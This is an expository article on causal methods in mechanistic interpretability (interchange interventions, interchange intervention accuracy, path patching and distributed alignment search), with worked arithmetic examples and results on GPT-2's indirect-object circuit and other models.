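# Causal tests of roles in neural networks: interchange interventions, distributed alignment search and causal scrubbing

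## What a role is, and how a causal test differs from a correlation

A causal test of a role is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher claims that part of the network computes a particular quantity, such as the carry in an addition, and that later parts use it. To test the claim, the researcher overwrites the numbers in that part while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts. In an interchange intervention, the new numbers come from a run on a second input. Distributed alignment search learns which combination of numbers to overwrite. Causal scrubbing simultaneously overwrites everything the claim treats as exchangeable.

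The tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Anyone with a network's weights can follow every multiplication, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) grants that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts. We still lack a description short enough to understand, and some assurance that it is true of the network and not merely plausible.

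### The network as a graph of computations

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones to determine how much attention each position gets. It then adds a transformed copy of the information at those positions, weighted by attention, to the current position's stream. A second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

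One can draw the whole run as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose arrows carry results from one computation into another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a bare chain as its example:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are activations, the numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input. An intervention overwrites one of these equations. If we set H₂ to zero, Y no longer depends on X. If we instead copy H₂ from a run on another input, Y becomes what that other input would have produced. In a chain, this happens no matter what information H₂ holds, so the copy alone reveals little about that information.

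### Roles and role graphs

A part's role in a network consists of what it computes from the input and how later parts use the result. In a network that adds numbers, for example, a part that computes the carry has no role in the addition if no later part uses its output. If removing a part ruins the addition, that part has some role, but identifying the role also requires knowing what the part computes.

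Take two-digit addition, with a₁ and a₀ for the tens and ones digits of the first number and b₁ and b₀ for those of the second. Three roles suffice:

- ones sum: s = a₀ + b₀
- tens sum: t = a₁ + b₁
- carry: c = 1 if s is 10 or more, otherwise 0

The answer is 10(t + c) + (s mod 10), where s mod 10 is the last digit of s. For 17 + 25, the ones sum s is 12, the tens sum t is 3 and the carry c is 1, so the answer is 42. If someone sets the carry to 0 and changes nothing else, the formula gives 32.

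Correct answers do not show that a network works this way. A network could compute 10t + s directly, which also gives 42 but involves no carry. The Stanford AI Lab makes the same point with a network that adds three numbers, where you can't tell from the totals whether it starts by adding the first two. Only an intervention can distinguish such hypotheses. It works in the carry example because only one of the hypotheses has a carry to overwrite.

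A hypothesis of this kind is a role graph, which has roles as nodes, arrows showing which role feeds which, and a map assigning roles to parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues define the arrows precisely, using a causal model in which each variable X has a range of values and a function F_X that sets its value from the other variables. Y is a parent of X if and only if F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y′) for some setting z of all the other variables and some two values y and y′ of Y. The carry c is a parent of the answer because, with s held at 12 and the tens sum t at 3, switching c from 1 to 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32. The tens sum is not a parent of the carry, because changing t never changes c.

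Geiger and colleagues, who work in the causal abstraction tradition, call a role graph a high-level causal model, while Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* calls it an interpretation. In *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's own computations, the interpretation, and a correspondence that maps each node of the interpretation to a different node of the network's graph. Every arrow in the interpretation must also exist in the network's graph. The researcher may first redraw the network's graph by splitting a sum into its terms or grouping several computations into one node, so the level of detail is partly the researcher's choice.

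Causal abstraction requires a more detailed map than causal scrubbing does. Its map includes a function from activation values to role values, so one could look up which activations mean "carry". The map in causal scrubbing specifies only which nodes match, and the test is whether activations are interchangeable between inputs for which the role has the same value.

A role graph that describes addition correctly may not describe how a network adds. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for the carry in two language models, Google's Gemma-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1. Its graph is slightly simpler than the one above, because the carry depends directly on the ones digits. (The text sets the threshold at a sum "greater than 10", but a sum of exactly 10 carries too.) The best of five methods, at its best layer, produced the predicted answer in 65% of interventions on Llama-3.1,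 which *MIB* counts as faint signs of a carry, and 44% on Gemma-2, which it counts as chance. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry, or may encode it in a form the methods cannot find. The second possibility deserves some weight because *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in the track for locating variables.

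### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known role map of a real language model. It studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

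A network can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to a circuit, a subgraph of the network responsible for a behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Heads | What they work from | What they change downstream |
|---|---|---|
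| Previous-token | The first "John", from the position just after it | Leave a record there that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | Both occurrences of "John" | Signal where the first one stood |
| Induction | The record left by the previous-token heads | Give the same signal by another route |
| Subject-inhibition | The duplication signal at the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
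| Name-mover | The names, under the influence of subject inhibition | Raise the logit of the name they attend to, mostly "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | The names | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | The names | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The evidence for the name movers covers both what they attend to and what they write. Their attention to the indirect object averages 0.59. Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then replaced the signal from the four subject-inhibition heads to the name movers with the signal from sentences containing three unrelated names. This increased the name movers' attention to the first "John".

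*Circuit Condensation* (2026) later uses the map as a hypothesis, assigning the output variable to the name movers and an intermediate variable to the subject-inhibition heads. But the map is incomplete. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs largely unexamined, and the model could no longer do the task once they disabled every MLP after the first layer.

### Why reading a role out is not enough

An easier way to look for a role is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the role's value from an activation. But a probe can mislead, as the addition example shows. Suppose an activation only lists the ones digits, using a separate entry for each possible value of each digit, set to 1 for the value present and 0 for the rest. A linear probe can multiply each entry by its digit value, add the results, and check whether the total exceeds 9.5. It then predicts the carry perfectly, even though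 the network has not yet computed it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran the corresponding experiment on language. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present in one encoder with 82.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for an encoder of the same design trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started from. When the simplest model started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, which is still above chance.

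This shows that the probe's accuracy barely depends on whether the task needs the property, so it is weak evidence that a model uses the property. It does not prove that the encoders ignored tense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision that found the same problem. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only a subset of those signals predicted how people categorized the object.

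### What deleting a part shows

Ablation, the deletion of a part, is an intervention, so it can show that the part matters, but it does not show what the part holds. If a model can no longer add after a head is removed, the head may have held the carry, the ones sum, or just a constant that later layers depend on. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly says that ablation identifies the causal importance of components but not the causal relations between them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) also say in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a list of influential components is not yet mechanistic understanding.

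A more selective replacement can test what information a head passes on. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John" and not the name itself. Deleting the heads could not have distinguished these two accounts, so a different test was needed. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences and measured the drop in performance as a share of the drop from replacing the subject-inhibition heads' output. The drop was at least 88% when the other sentences had a different position signal, and under 8% when they had a different name in the same position.

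Deleting a part can also make it look unimportant when the model does use it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers together, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They guessed that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of self-repair varies from input to input.

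The result of deleting an activation also depends heavily on what the experimenter puts in its place. Suppose a part of the network outputs 7 when there is a carry and 5 when there is none.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0, a number the later layers have never met.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average over some reference set of inputs. With random digits 45% of sums carry, so the average is 5.9, which never occurs either.
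- Resampling ablation uses the part's output on another input drawn at random, so the later layers receive a genuine 5 or 7 that has nothing to do with the sum in hand.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used means instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which the circuit needs. Redwood Research argues that both zeros and means test the wrong claim. People who call a part unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that later layers would tolerate any value in its place. Resampling removes that information while keeping the usual spread of values.

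Resampling seems better suited to the claims researchers usually want to make, but its scores need a baseline. A randomly drawn carry matches the true one about half the time, so a network that depends entirely on this part would still get about half its sums right.

### Three separate questions

A claim that part of a network plays a role raises three questions. Does changing the part's output change the network's answer as predicted, is the part needed, and is anything else involved? A claim can hold up on one question and fail on another, as a toy case adapted from Wang and colleagues shows. Suppose two identical parts each output 1 for a carry and 0 otherwise, and later layers add ten if either part outputs 1.

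Interchange interventions test whether the answer changes as predicted when the part thought to play a role is given the value it takes on another input. In a sum without a carry, switching one of the two parts from 0 to 1 raises the answer by ten, as a graph with a single carry predicts. In a sum with a carry, the graph predicts that switching the same part from 1 to 0 will lower the answer by ten, but the answer stays the same because the other part still outputs 1. An experimenter who tested only sums without a carry would see a perfect score.

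A test of necessity measures whether the network needs the role. It compares F(M), the performance of the whole network M, with F(M∖K), its performance after ablation of a set of parts K. The set is necessary to the extent that F(M∖K) falls below F(M). If K is one of the two carry parts, zero ablation does not lower performance, because 0 means "no carry" and the other part still signals any carry. Resampling the same part spoils about a quarter of all sums, those without a carry that receive a 1. Necessity is therefore relative to the kind of ablation and to what else is still running. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly after researchers silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, but had not recovered by the end of the delay when they silenced it in both.

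A sufficiency test instead ablates everything outside K and measures how close F(K) stays to F(M). Causal scrubbing takes this approach furthest by resampling whatever the hypothesis leaves out. The IOI circuit alone kept 87% of the model's average logit gap of 3.56 between the two names. Sufficiency does not rule out other contributors. In the toy case, one carry part suffices under zero ablation, though the network uses both.

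Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, completeness, which tests whether the circuit and the model still match when the same further knockouts are applied to both. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's full logit gap, closer than the 26-head circuit, but it failed the completeness check under random knockouts. The 26-head circuit passed under random knockouts, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made its logit gap differ from the model's by up to 3.09, most of the original gap.

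## Swapping activations between inputs and scoring the predicted answer

Testing a claim about an attention head's role requires an interchange intervention, because knocking out the head cannot show what information it holds. The researcher copies an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another, and the claim must correctly predict the exact answer the model then gives.

### The procedure on a carry

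Suppose a researcher claims that one site in an addition network, such as the residual stream at one token position after a given layer, holds the carry. The test needs a base input, which the network will answer, and a source input, which only supplies an activation. Take 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source.

1. Run the network on the source, 18 + 11, and store the activation at the site.
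2. Run it on the base, 27 + 64, and overwrite the activation at the site with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the answer.
4. Work out the answer that the role graph gives under the same swap, and compare the two.

In the role graph for addition, the base has a ones sum of 11, a tens sum of 8 and a carry of 1. The source has a ones sum of 9, a tens sum of 2 and a carry of 0. If the source's carry replaces the base's, the formula 10(t + c) + (s mod 10) gives 10(8 + 0) + 1 = 81. The network passes on this pair if it answers 81, which is the wrong answer to both addition problems. A swap that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce that number.

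Other answers point to other roles:

| What the site passes on to later layers | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 |
| The carry | 81 |
| The tens sum | 31 |
| The ones sum, from which later layers work out the carry | 89 |
| The carry and the tens sum | 21 |
| Everything about the input | 29 |

An answer of 21 would count as a failure even though the site holds the carry. Step 2 copies the whole activation (whole-state patching), so it also copies anything else at the site. Distributed alignment search addresses this by learning which directions to copy.

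The same pair is also worth running in reverse, with 18 + 11 as the base. The role graph then predicts 39. In the toy network with duplicate carry parts, swapping one of them gives the predicted answer in this direction but not in the other.

### How much an answer moves, and by which route

Researchers often report a swap as the size of an effect. Causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics, splits the total effect of changing the input into a part that passes through a chosen variable and a part that goes around it. Geiger and colleagues write both parts as interchange interventions. In the carry example:

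- The total effect of changing the input from 27 + 64 to 18 + 11 is 29 − 91 = −62.
- The indirect effect, through the carry, is 81 − 91 = −10.
- The direct effect, around the carry, comes from running 18 + 11 with the carry held at 1. It is 39 − 91 = −52.

The two parts add up to the total here because the carry enters the formula as a separate term, but they may not add up in a network with interactions. An effect size is also weaker evidence than a predicted answer, because a site that shifts the answer by ten might hold either the carry or one unit of the tens sum.

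Swapping the activation at a site normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching confines the change to one route, for example from the subject-inhibition heads to the name movers in the IOI circuit. The researcher runs the base prompt with the subject-inhibition heads set to their source values and other chosen parts held at their base values, and stores what the name movers compute. The researcher then runs the base prompt again, using the stored values for the name movers without intervening on the subject-inhibition heads. Any change in the answer on this second run is due to the effect along that route.

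Geiger and colleagues point out that "activation patching" usually means an interchange intervention, but that some researchers also use it for ablations or for arbitrary edits of an activation. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "patching" alone where the new activation values came from.

### From arithmetic to sentences

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a general method for testing role graphs. Researchers write down a causal model that might explain the behaviour, search for sites that might hold its variables, and run interchange interventions at those sites. In the paper's worked example, a network adds three digits x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that a site L₁ holds x + y. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's L₁ activation with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

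For the hypothesis to hold exactly, the network and the role graph must agree on every pair of inputs. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs. If the two agree on every pair, nothing downstream is using z from L₁, although a probe might still be able to read it there. If L₁ passed on the full total, the swap above would give 15.

In the main test, the network had to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset was synthetic and full of words such as "every" and "not every". For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The dataset comes with an algorithm that compares matching phrases in the two sentences, then combines the results step by step up a tree. Empty placeholder tokens keep matching words at matching positions, so swapping activations at a fixed position is meaningful.

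A classifier built on Google's language model BERT got 88.5% of the hard test set right, and an older recurrent network got 46.3%. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues asked whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree. Their swaps tested, for instance, whether the network computes the relation between the two object phrases and then uses it. They concluded that BERT partially realizes the algorithm's causal structure and the recurrent network does not. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) likewise describes BERT as partially representing the relation between phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread". It hypothesizes that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it were trained to represent that relation fully.

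### Interchange intervention accuracy

"Partially" calls for a number. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. For a set D of base–source pairs (b, s),

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ N(b; L ← s) = C(b; R ← s) ],

where the sum runs over the pairs in D. N(b; L ← s) is the network's answer on b when site L has its value from s, and C(b; R ← s) is the role graph's answer on b when role R has its value from s. The bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

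If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the formula compares the network's normal answer with the role graph's. IIA then equals ordinary accuracy if the role graph solves the task.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of scores. To define a score, a researcher chooses how to compare outcomes, how likely each intervention is to be in the test, and how to combine the results. IIA scores each match as 1 and each mismatch as 0, then takes the average. Comparing the probabilities the network assigns would give a finer score. Reporting the worst case instead of the average would expose a site that works for nearly every value of the role but always fails for one.

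The choice of interventions matters most. Suppose a test of the carry uses 100 pairs, and in 60 of them the base and source have the same carry. For those 60 the role graph predicts that the swap leaves the answer alone. Suppose also that the network adds correctly and that no pair has equal tens sums. Three sites would then score as follows:

| What the site passes on | Right on the 60 pairs with equal carries | Right on the 40 pairs with different carries | IIA |
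|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| The carry | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| The carry and the tens sum | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An inert site scores 60% because swapping its activations leaves the answer unchanged, which is the predicted result for the 60 pairs whose inputs have the same carry. It is wrong on the other 40, where the swap should change the answer. Even a site with an IIA of 80% is right on only half of those 40 pairs if it is right on all 60 easy ones. Drawing digits at random hardly helps, because two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time.

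The 60 pairs are still worth keeping because they can show whether a site holds information other than the carry. For example, if the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 38 + 15, both have a carry. Swapping the activations at a site that holds only the carry leaves the answer at 91, but if the site also passes on the tens sum, the answer changes to 51. It seems best to report the two groups separately, since a single average can hide either kind of failure.

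Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes four shapes as input and outputs True if both the first pair and the second pair contain matching shapes, or if neither does. The base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), and both give False. Replacing the base's value for the role "the second pair is equal" with the source's value makes both pairs count as equal, so the predicted answer is True. The swap therefore cannot produce the predicted answer just by carrying over the source's answer.

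With only two possible outputs, any disturbance that flips the answer would look like success on a pair where the swap should flip it, so it helps to test more swaps. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 base–source pairs for each role, and 531,441 combinations if each role takes its value from its own source. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the role graph and report that the network and the graph agree in all of these cases.

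### Inferring a role from many swaps

Computing IIA requires a proposed role to test. When nobody has a good guess about a component's role, a researcher can run every possible swap at that component and look for a pattern. An input swap graph records the results, with one node for each input. An arrow from input x to input x′ means that the answer on x stays the same when the component takes the value it has on x′.

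Suppose a processor outputs a plus the last digit of b, and one of its components holds that digit, but a researcher knows neither fact. With a = 12 and b = 30, the processor outputs 12. If the researcher replaces the component's value with the one it has when a = 23 and b = 11, the output becomes 13. One swap is weak evidence of the component's role, so the researcher tries many. Swapping the component's value among inputs with b = 30, 50 or 80 doesn't change the output, and neither does swapping between inputs with b = 11 and 41, but swapping between the two groups does. The inputs in each group share the last digit of b, so the researcher can guess, without seeing the program, that the component holds that digit.

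On one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, the groups largely match the indirect object, which fits the role that Wang and colleagues gave these heads. But the inference from groups to roles can go wrong:

- Suppose a program outputs a × b and the component holds b. An input with a = 0 gives 0 whatever value the component takes, while an input with a = 3 does not tolerate the same exchanges. Some arrows then run only one way, and the inputs don't fall into clean groups.
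- Suppose a program adds a and b and outputs only whether the sum is odd. A component that holds the sum can exchange 3 for 5 or 7 without any effect, so the graph suggests that it holds only "odd" or "even".

The second problem (the lost sum) also affects IIA. A role graph in which the component holds the sum and one in which it holds only the parity would both score 100%, because they make the same prediction for every swap. No experiment that measures only the final answer can distinguish them, but comparing the network's full distribution over next tokens can. Limiting the inputs to a few possible values of each candidate role also makes accidental matches easier to spot. The method's drawback is that the number of runs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 100 inputs need about 10,000 runs.

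### Two roles in the indirect object circuit

*Circuit Condensation* used IIA to score two roles in GPT-2 small: the name movers' output and the signal that the subject-inhibition heads send them. Each score comes from three random seeds, with 200 prompt pairs per seed.

The experiment compared the unmodified model with two circuits. The frozen circuit keeps GPT-2's weights and a subset of its connections. The condensed circuit comes from a procedure that repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains a small set of extra weights to restore the original output probabilities. The procedure undoes a removal if the model loses too much accuracy on the task or gets too much worse at predicting ordinary text. In both circuits, the removed connections carry activations from a prompt with a different correct answer.

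| What the experiment swapped | Unmodified GPT-2 | Frozen circuit | Condensed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Subject-inhibition signal to the name movers | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.930 |
| Control: connections from heads with no published role | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Control: a task with no published role map | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The controls show that these pairs don't have the problem of the 60 easy sums. A swap that has no effect scores almost zero, so the predicted answer must differ from the original answer in nearly every pair. The score of 0.645 is also well above the score from swapping irrelevant heads.

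The subject-inhibition score is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the near-perfect score for the name movers. The name movers write directly to the logits, so copying their output copies the name they promote, whatever caused them to promote it. When the subject-inhibition output is swapped instead, the name movers still have to respond to the new signal. About a third of these swaps failed to produce the predicted answer in the unmodified model, so the role Wang and colleagues give the subject-inhibition heads is only part of what decides GPT-2's answer. A plausible reason is that the swap changes what reaches the name movers but leaves other routes unchanged, including the backup name movers, which still receive the base prompt's signal.

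This would also explain why the score rises in the condensed circuit, which has fewer competing routes. It has 24 heads, compared with 61 in the frozen circuit, and drops three of the eight backup name movers. To test the effect of size, *Circuit Condensation* cut the frozen circuit down to the same number of connections as the condensed one. The smaller frozen circuit fell to chance on the task for two of the three seeds. On the third seed it still worked and scored 0.845 on the subject-inhibition swap, compared with 0.965 for the condensed circuit. Size may account for much of the gap, but one seed is weak evidence.

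The 0.930 figure was measured on a retrained model. Its output probabilities stay close to GPT-2's, but the training objective constrains only the outputs, not how the model computes them. The relevant figure for how GPT-2 itself does the task is therefore 0.645.

*Circuit Condensation* ran a coarser version of the test that swapped everything in the circuit at once. Such a swap produces the source's answer, as it does in the bare chain of computations, so this version saturated and served only as a control.

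### Moving a computation to another prompt

A swap can also test whether an activation carries the requested operation, such as addition or subtraction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran this test on attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked the models to do arithmetic, compare numbers, identify properties of digits, determine the order of dates, or add and subtract clock times.

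The heads first went through three easier checks:

- **Necessity.** Setting the head's output to zero had to damage one kind of prompt more than the others.
- **Decoding.** A simple probe had to read task information from the activations.
- **Restoration.** With the head zeroed, putting back its own original activation at the prompt's tokens had to repair most of the damage.

The transfer test then copied a head's activation from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt asking for the largest number into one that listed the same numbers and asked for the smallest. If the head carries the operation, the model should now favour the largest number. Quirke required the model's top answer to change and the effect to be larger than those of matched controls. In one control, the source and target prompts asked for the same operation in different contexts, and in another they asked for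 different operations with the same answer.

The clearest case concerns clock times in Qwen. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. For the leading head, restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in the control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The probability of irrelevant answers also rose. The copied activation seems to have carried general context rather than the instruction to add.

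Eight heads or groups of heads had passed all three checks and made most of their contribution at the prompt's tokens. None of them transferred. In five cases the effect was close to zero or in the wrong direction, and in three it was no more specific than the controls. Quirke concludes that necessity, decoding and restoration together do not establish that a component carries a reusable computation.

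The result is less surprising given what the checks measured. Necessity and restoration both relied on zeroing a head. Zeroing a head that adds roughly the same vector on every prompt could do great damage, and restoring it could repair that damage, even if the head held no information about the operation. The decoding check was also less strict than the transfer test. Activations from the five selected Mistral comparison heads identified the kind of prompt with 91% accuracy, but a probe on the leading head identified the requested comparison only 4% of the time, so one would not expect that head to carry "largest" into another prompt. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that the three checks can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that heads whose activations reveal the operation fail to transfer it.

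### What a failed transfer rules out

A failed transfer is evidence against a specific role graph, in which this head supplies the operation and later layers rely on what it supplies. It does not show that the head has no role, or that the model has no internal state for the operation.

One reason is redundancy, since the target prompt still contains its own instruction and other heads can read it. The copied activation has to override those heads, much as a carry part switched to 0 has to override its duplicate. In Quirke's controls on Qwen, adding a vector that represents a task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect, and the success rate stayed at 0%.

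The experiment also lacked a known success to compare with. To show that an override is possible, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state for the operation. Adding a vector there raised the rate of overridden answers from 4% to 94%, against 33% for the strongest control. The other two runs formed no such state, so they couldn't test the method. The successful override changed the residual stream rather than the output of an attention head, so nobody knows whether the transfer test would have detected an operation in the larger models' heads if it had been there.

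The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and only attention heads, so it could miss an operation spread over several heads and MLPs. Quirke separately tested a direction in Qwen's residual stream on prompts of the form (a ± b) × c and (a ± b) + c. A probe could easily tell plus from minus there, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. With 0 successes in 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 10.9%. On the multiplication prompts, the added vector hardly changed the output when steering one way, which makes that half of the result less informative.

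Copying a head's entire output also transfers information unrelated to the operation being tested, which may hide the operation's effect. Quirke also copied only part of one Qwen head's activation, a few directions that seemed to encode which item in an ordered set the prompt asked for. Adding an amplified version of this signal at a later layer raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 0.222, but changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model had been close to undecided. The directions came from a statistical decomposition that finds those along which the activations vary most, which may not be the ones that later layers use.

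## Learning which directions carry a role: distributed alignment search

Copying part of an activation tests a role more precisely than copying all of it, provided the researcher picks the right part. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds that part by training a set of directions in the activation until swapping values along them makes the network give the answers that the role graph predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method.

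### Why swapping single neurons can miss a role

A neuron here is just one of the numbers in an activation. Before DAS, researchers matched each role to its own group of neurons and tried one grouping after another. But a network can spread a role over many neurons and use each neuron for several roles. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that has only two hidden neurons. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true:

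H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The answer is True if O is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where O is 0.08. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input vector rotated by 20°.

Suppose a role graph has two roles, one for the first input and one for the second. To test whether H₁ holds the first input, we use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The role graph predicts True, because the base's second input is already true and the swap makes the first one true. In the network, the swap sets H₁ to 0.60 and leaves H₂ at 0.94, so O is −0.26 and the answer is False. Swapping H₂ instead makes O −0.86, so the answer is also False. On this evidence, neither neuron holds the first input.

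The failure came from the choice of coordinates, because the hidden layer does keep the two inputs separate. If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20°, its new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of these and rotating the vector forward again gives O = 0.08, so the network outputs True, as predicted.

### The distributed interchange

A distributed interchange swaps the activation along chosen directions and leaves everything else at its base value. Let h_b and h_s be the activations at the site on the base and source inputs, and let P be a matrix whose k columns are the chosen directions. The columns are orthonormal: each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The new activation is

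h_new = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Multiplying by Pᵀ measures how far the source differs from the base along each direction. Multiplying by P turns those k measurements back into a vector, which the formula adds to the base activation.

Suppose h_b = (2, 0), h_s = (0, 4), and the only direction is (1, 1)/√2.

1. The difference h_s − h_b is (−2, 4).
2. Its length along the direction is (−2 + 4)/√2 = √2.
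3. Turned back into a vector, this is √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1).
4. The new activation is (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1).

The two numbers in the result add up to 4, as in the source, and differ by 2, as in the base. If later layers read a role from the sum and something else from the difference, this swap changes only the role. Swapping whole neurons cannot do this. Copying the first neuron gives (0, 0), copying the second gives (2, 4), and copying both gives (0, 4), which has the right sum but also the source's difference.

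Geiger and colleagues describe the same operation as rotating the activation, replacing some of its coordinates with the source's rotated coordinates, and rotating back. Whole-state patching is the special case where P contains every direction, and a single-neuron swap is the case where P is one coordinate axis. Swapping two roles from two different sources requires a second term whose directions are all at right angles to those of the first role.

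### Training the rotation

DAS needs a role graph, a site and a number of directions k, and it starts from random directions. For the claim that a site holds the carry, training goes as follows:

1. Draw a base and a source, such as 27 + 64 and 18 + 11, and work out the role graph's answer when the base gets the source's carry. Here it is 81.
2. Run the network on the base with the distributed interchange at the site, and look up the probability it gives to 81.
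3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, and 0.9 gives 0.1.
4. Work out how the loss would change with small changes in the directions, and adjust them to reduce it. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then fix the directions and compute IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

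A probe also learns a direction, but it is trained to predict the carry from the activation. DAS is trained to find directions where changing the activation makes the network answer as if the carry had changed, so information that later layers don't use doesn't help.

The held-out pairs matter because the method has many ways to fit the training pairs. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a full rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. The researcher also has to repeat the search at several sites and for several values of k, and picking the best run inflates its score. The cleanest arrangement uses one set of pairs for training, a second for choosing among runs and a third for the reported score.

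Searching over k is expensive too. An activation of 1,024 numbers allows 1,024 choices, and a researcher who tries only a few may miss the right one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. It gives each role a window of rotated coordinates between two boundaries, a and b, and assigns each coordinate i a weight

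m_i = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The new coordinate is m_i times the source's value plus (1 − m_i) times the base's. With boundaries at 2 and 6 and β = 1, coordinate 4 has a weight of 0.78 and coordinate 8 a weight of 0.12. Since these weights change smoothly with a and b, training can move the boundaries in the same way as it moves the rotation. It also lowers β as it goes, which sharpens the window. At β = 0.1, coordinate 4 has a weight of almost exactly 1 and coordinate 8 almost exactly 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1.

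### Equality and entailment

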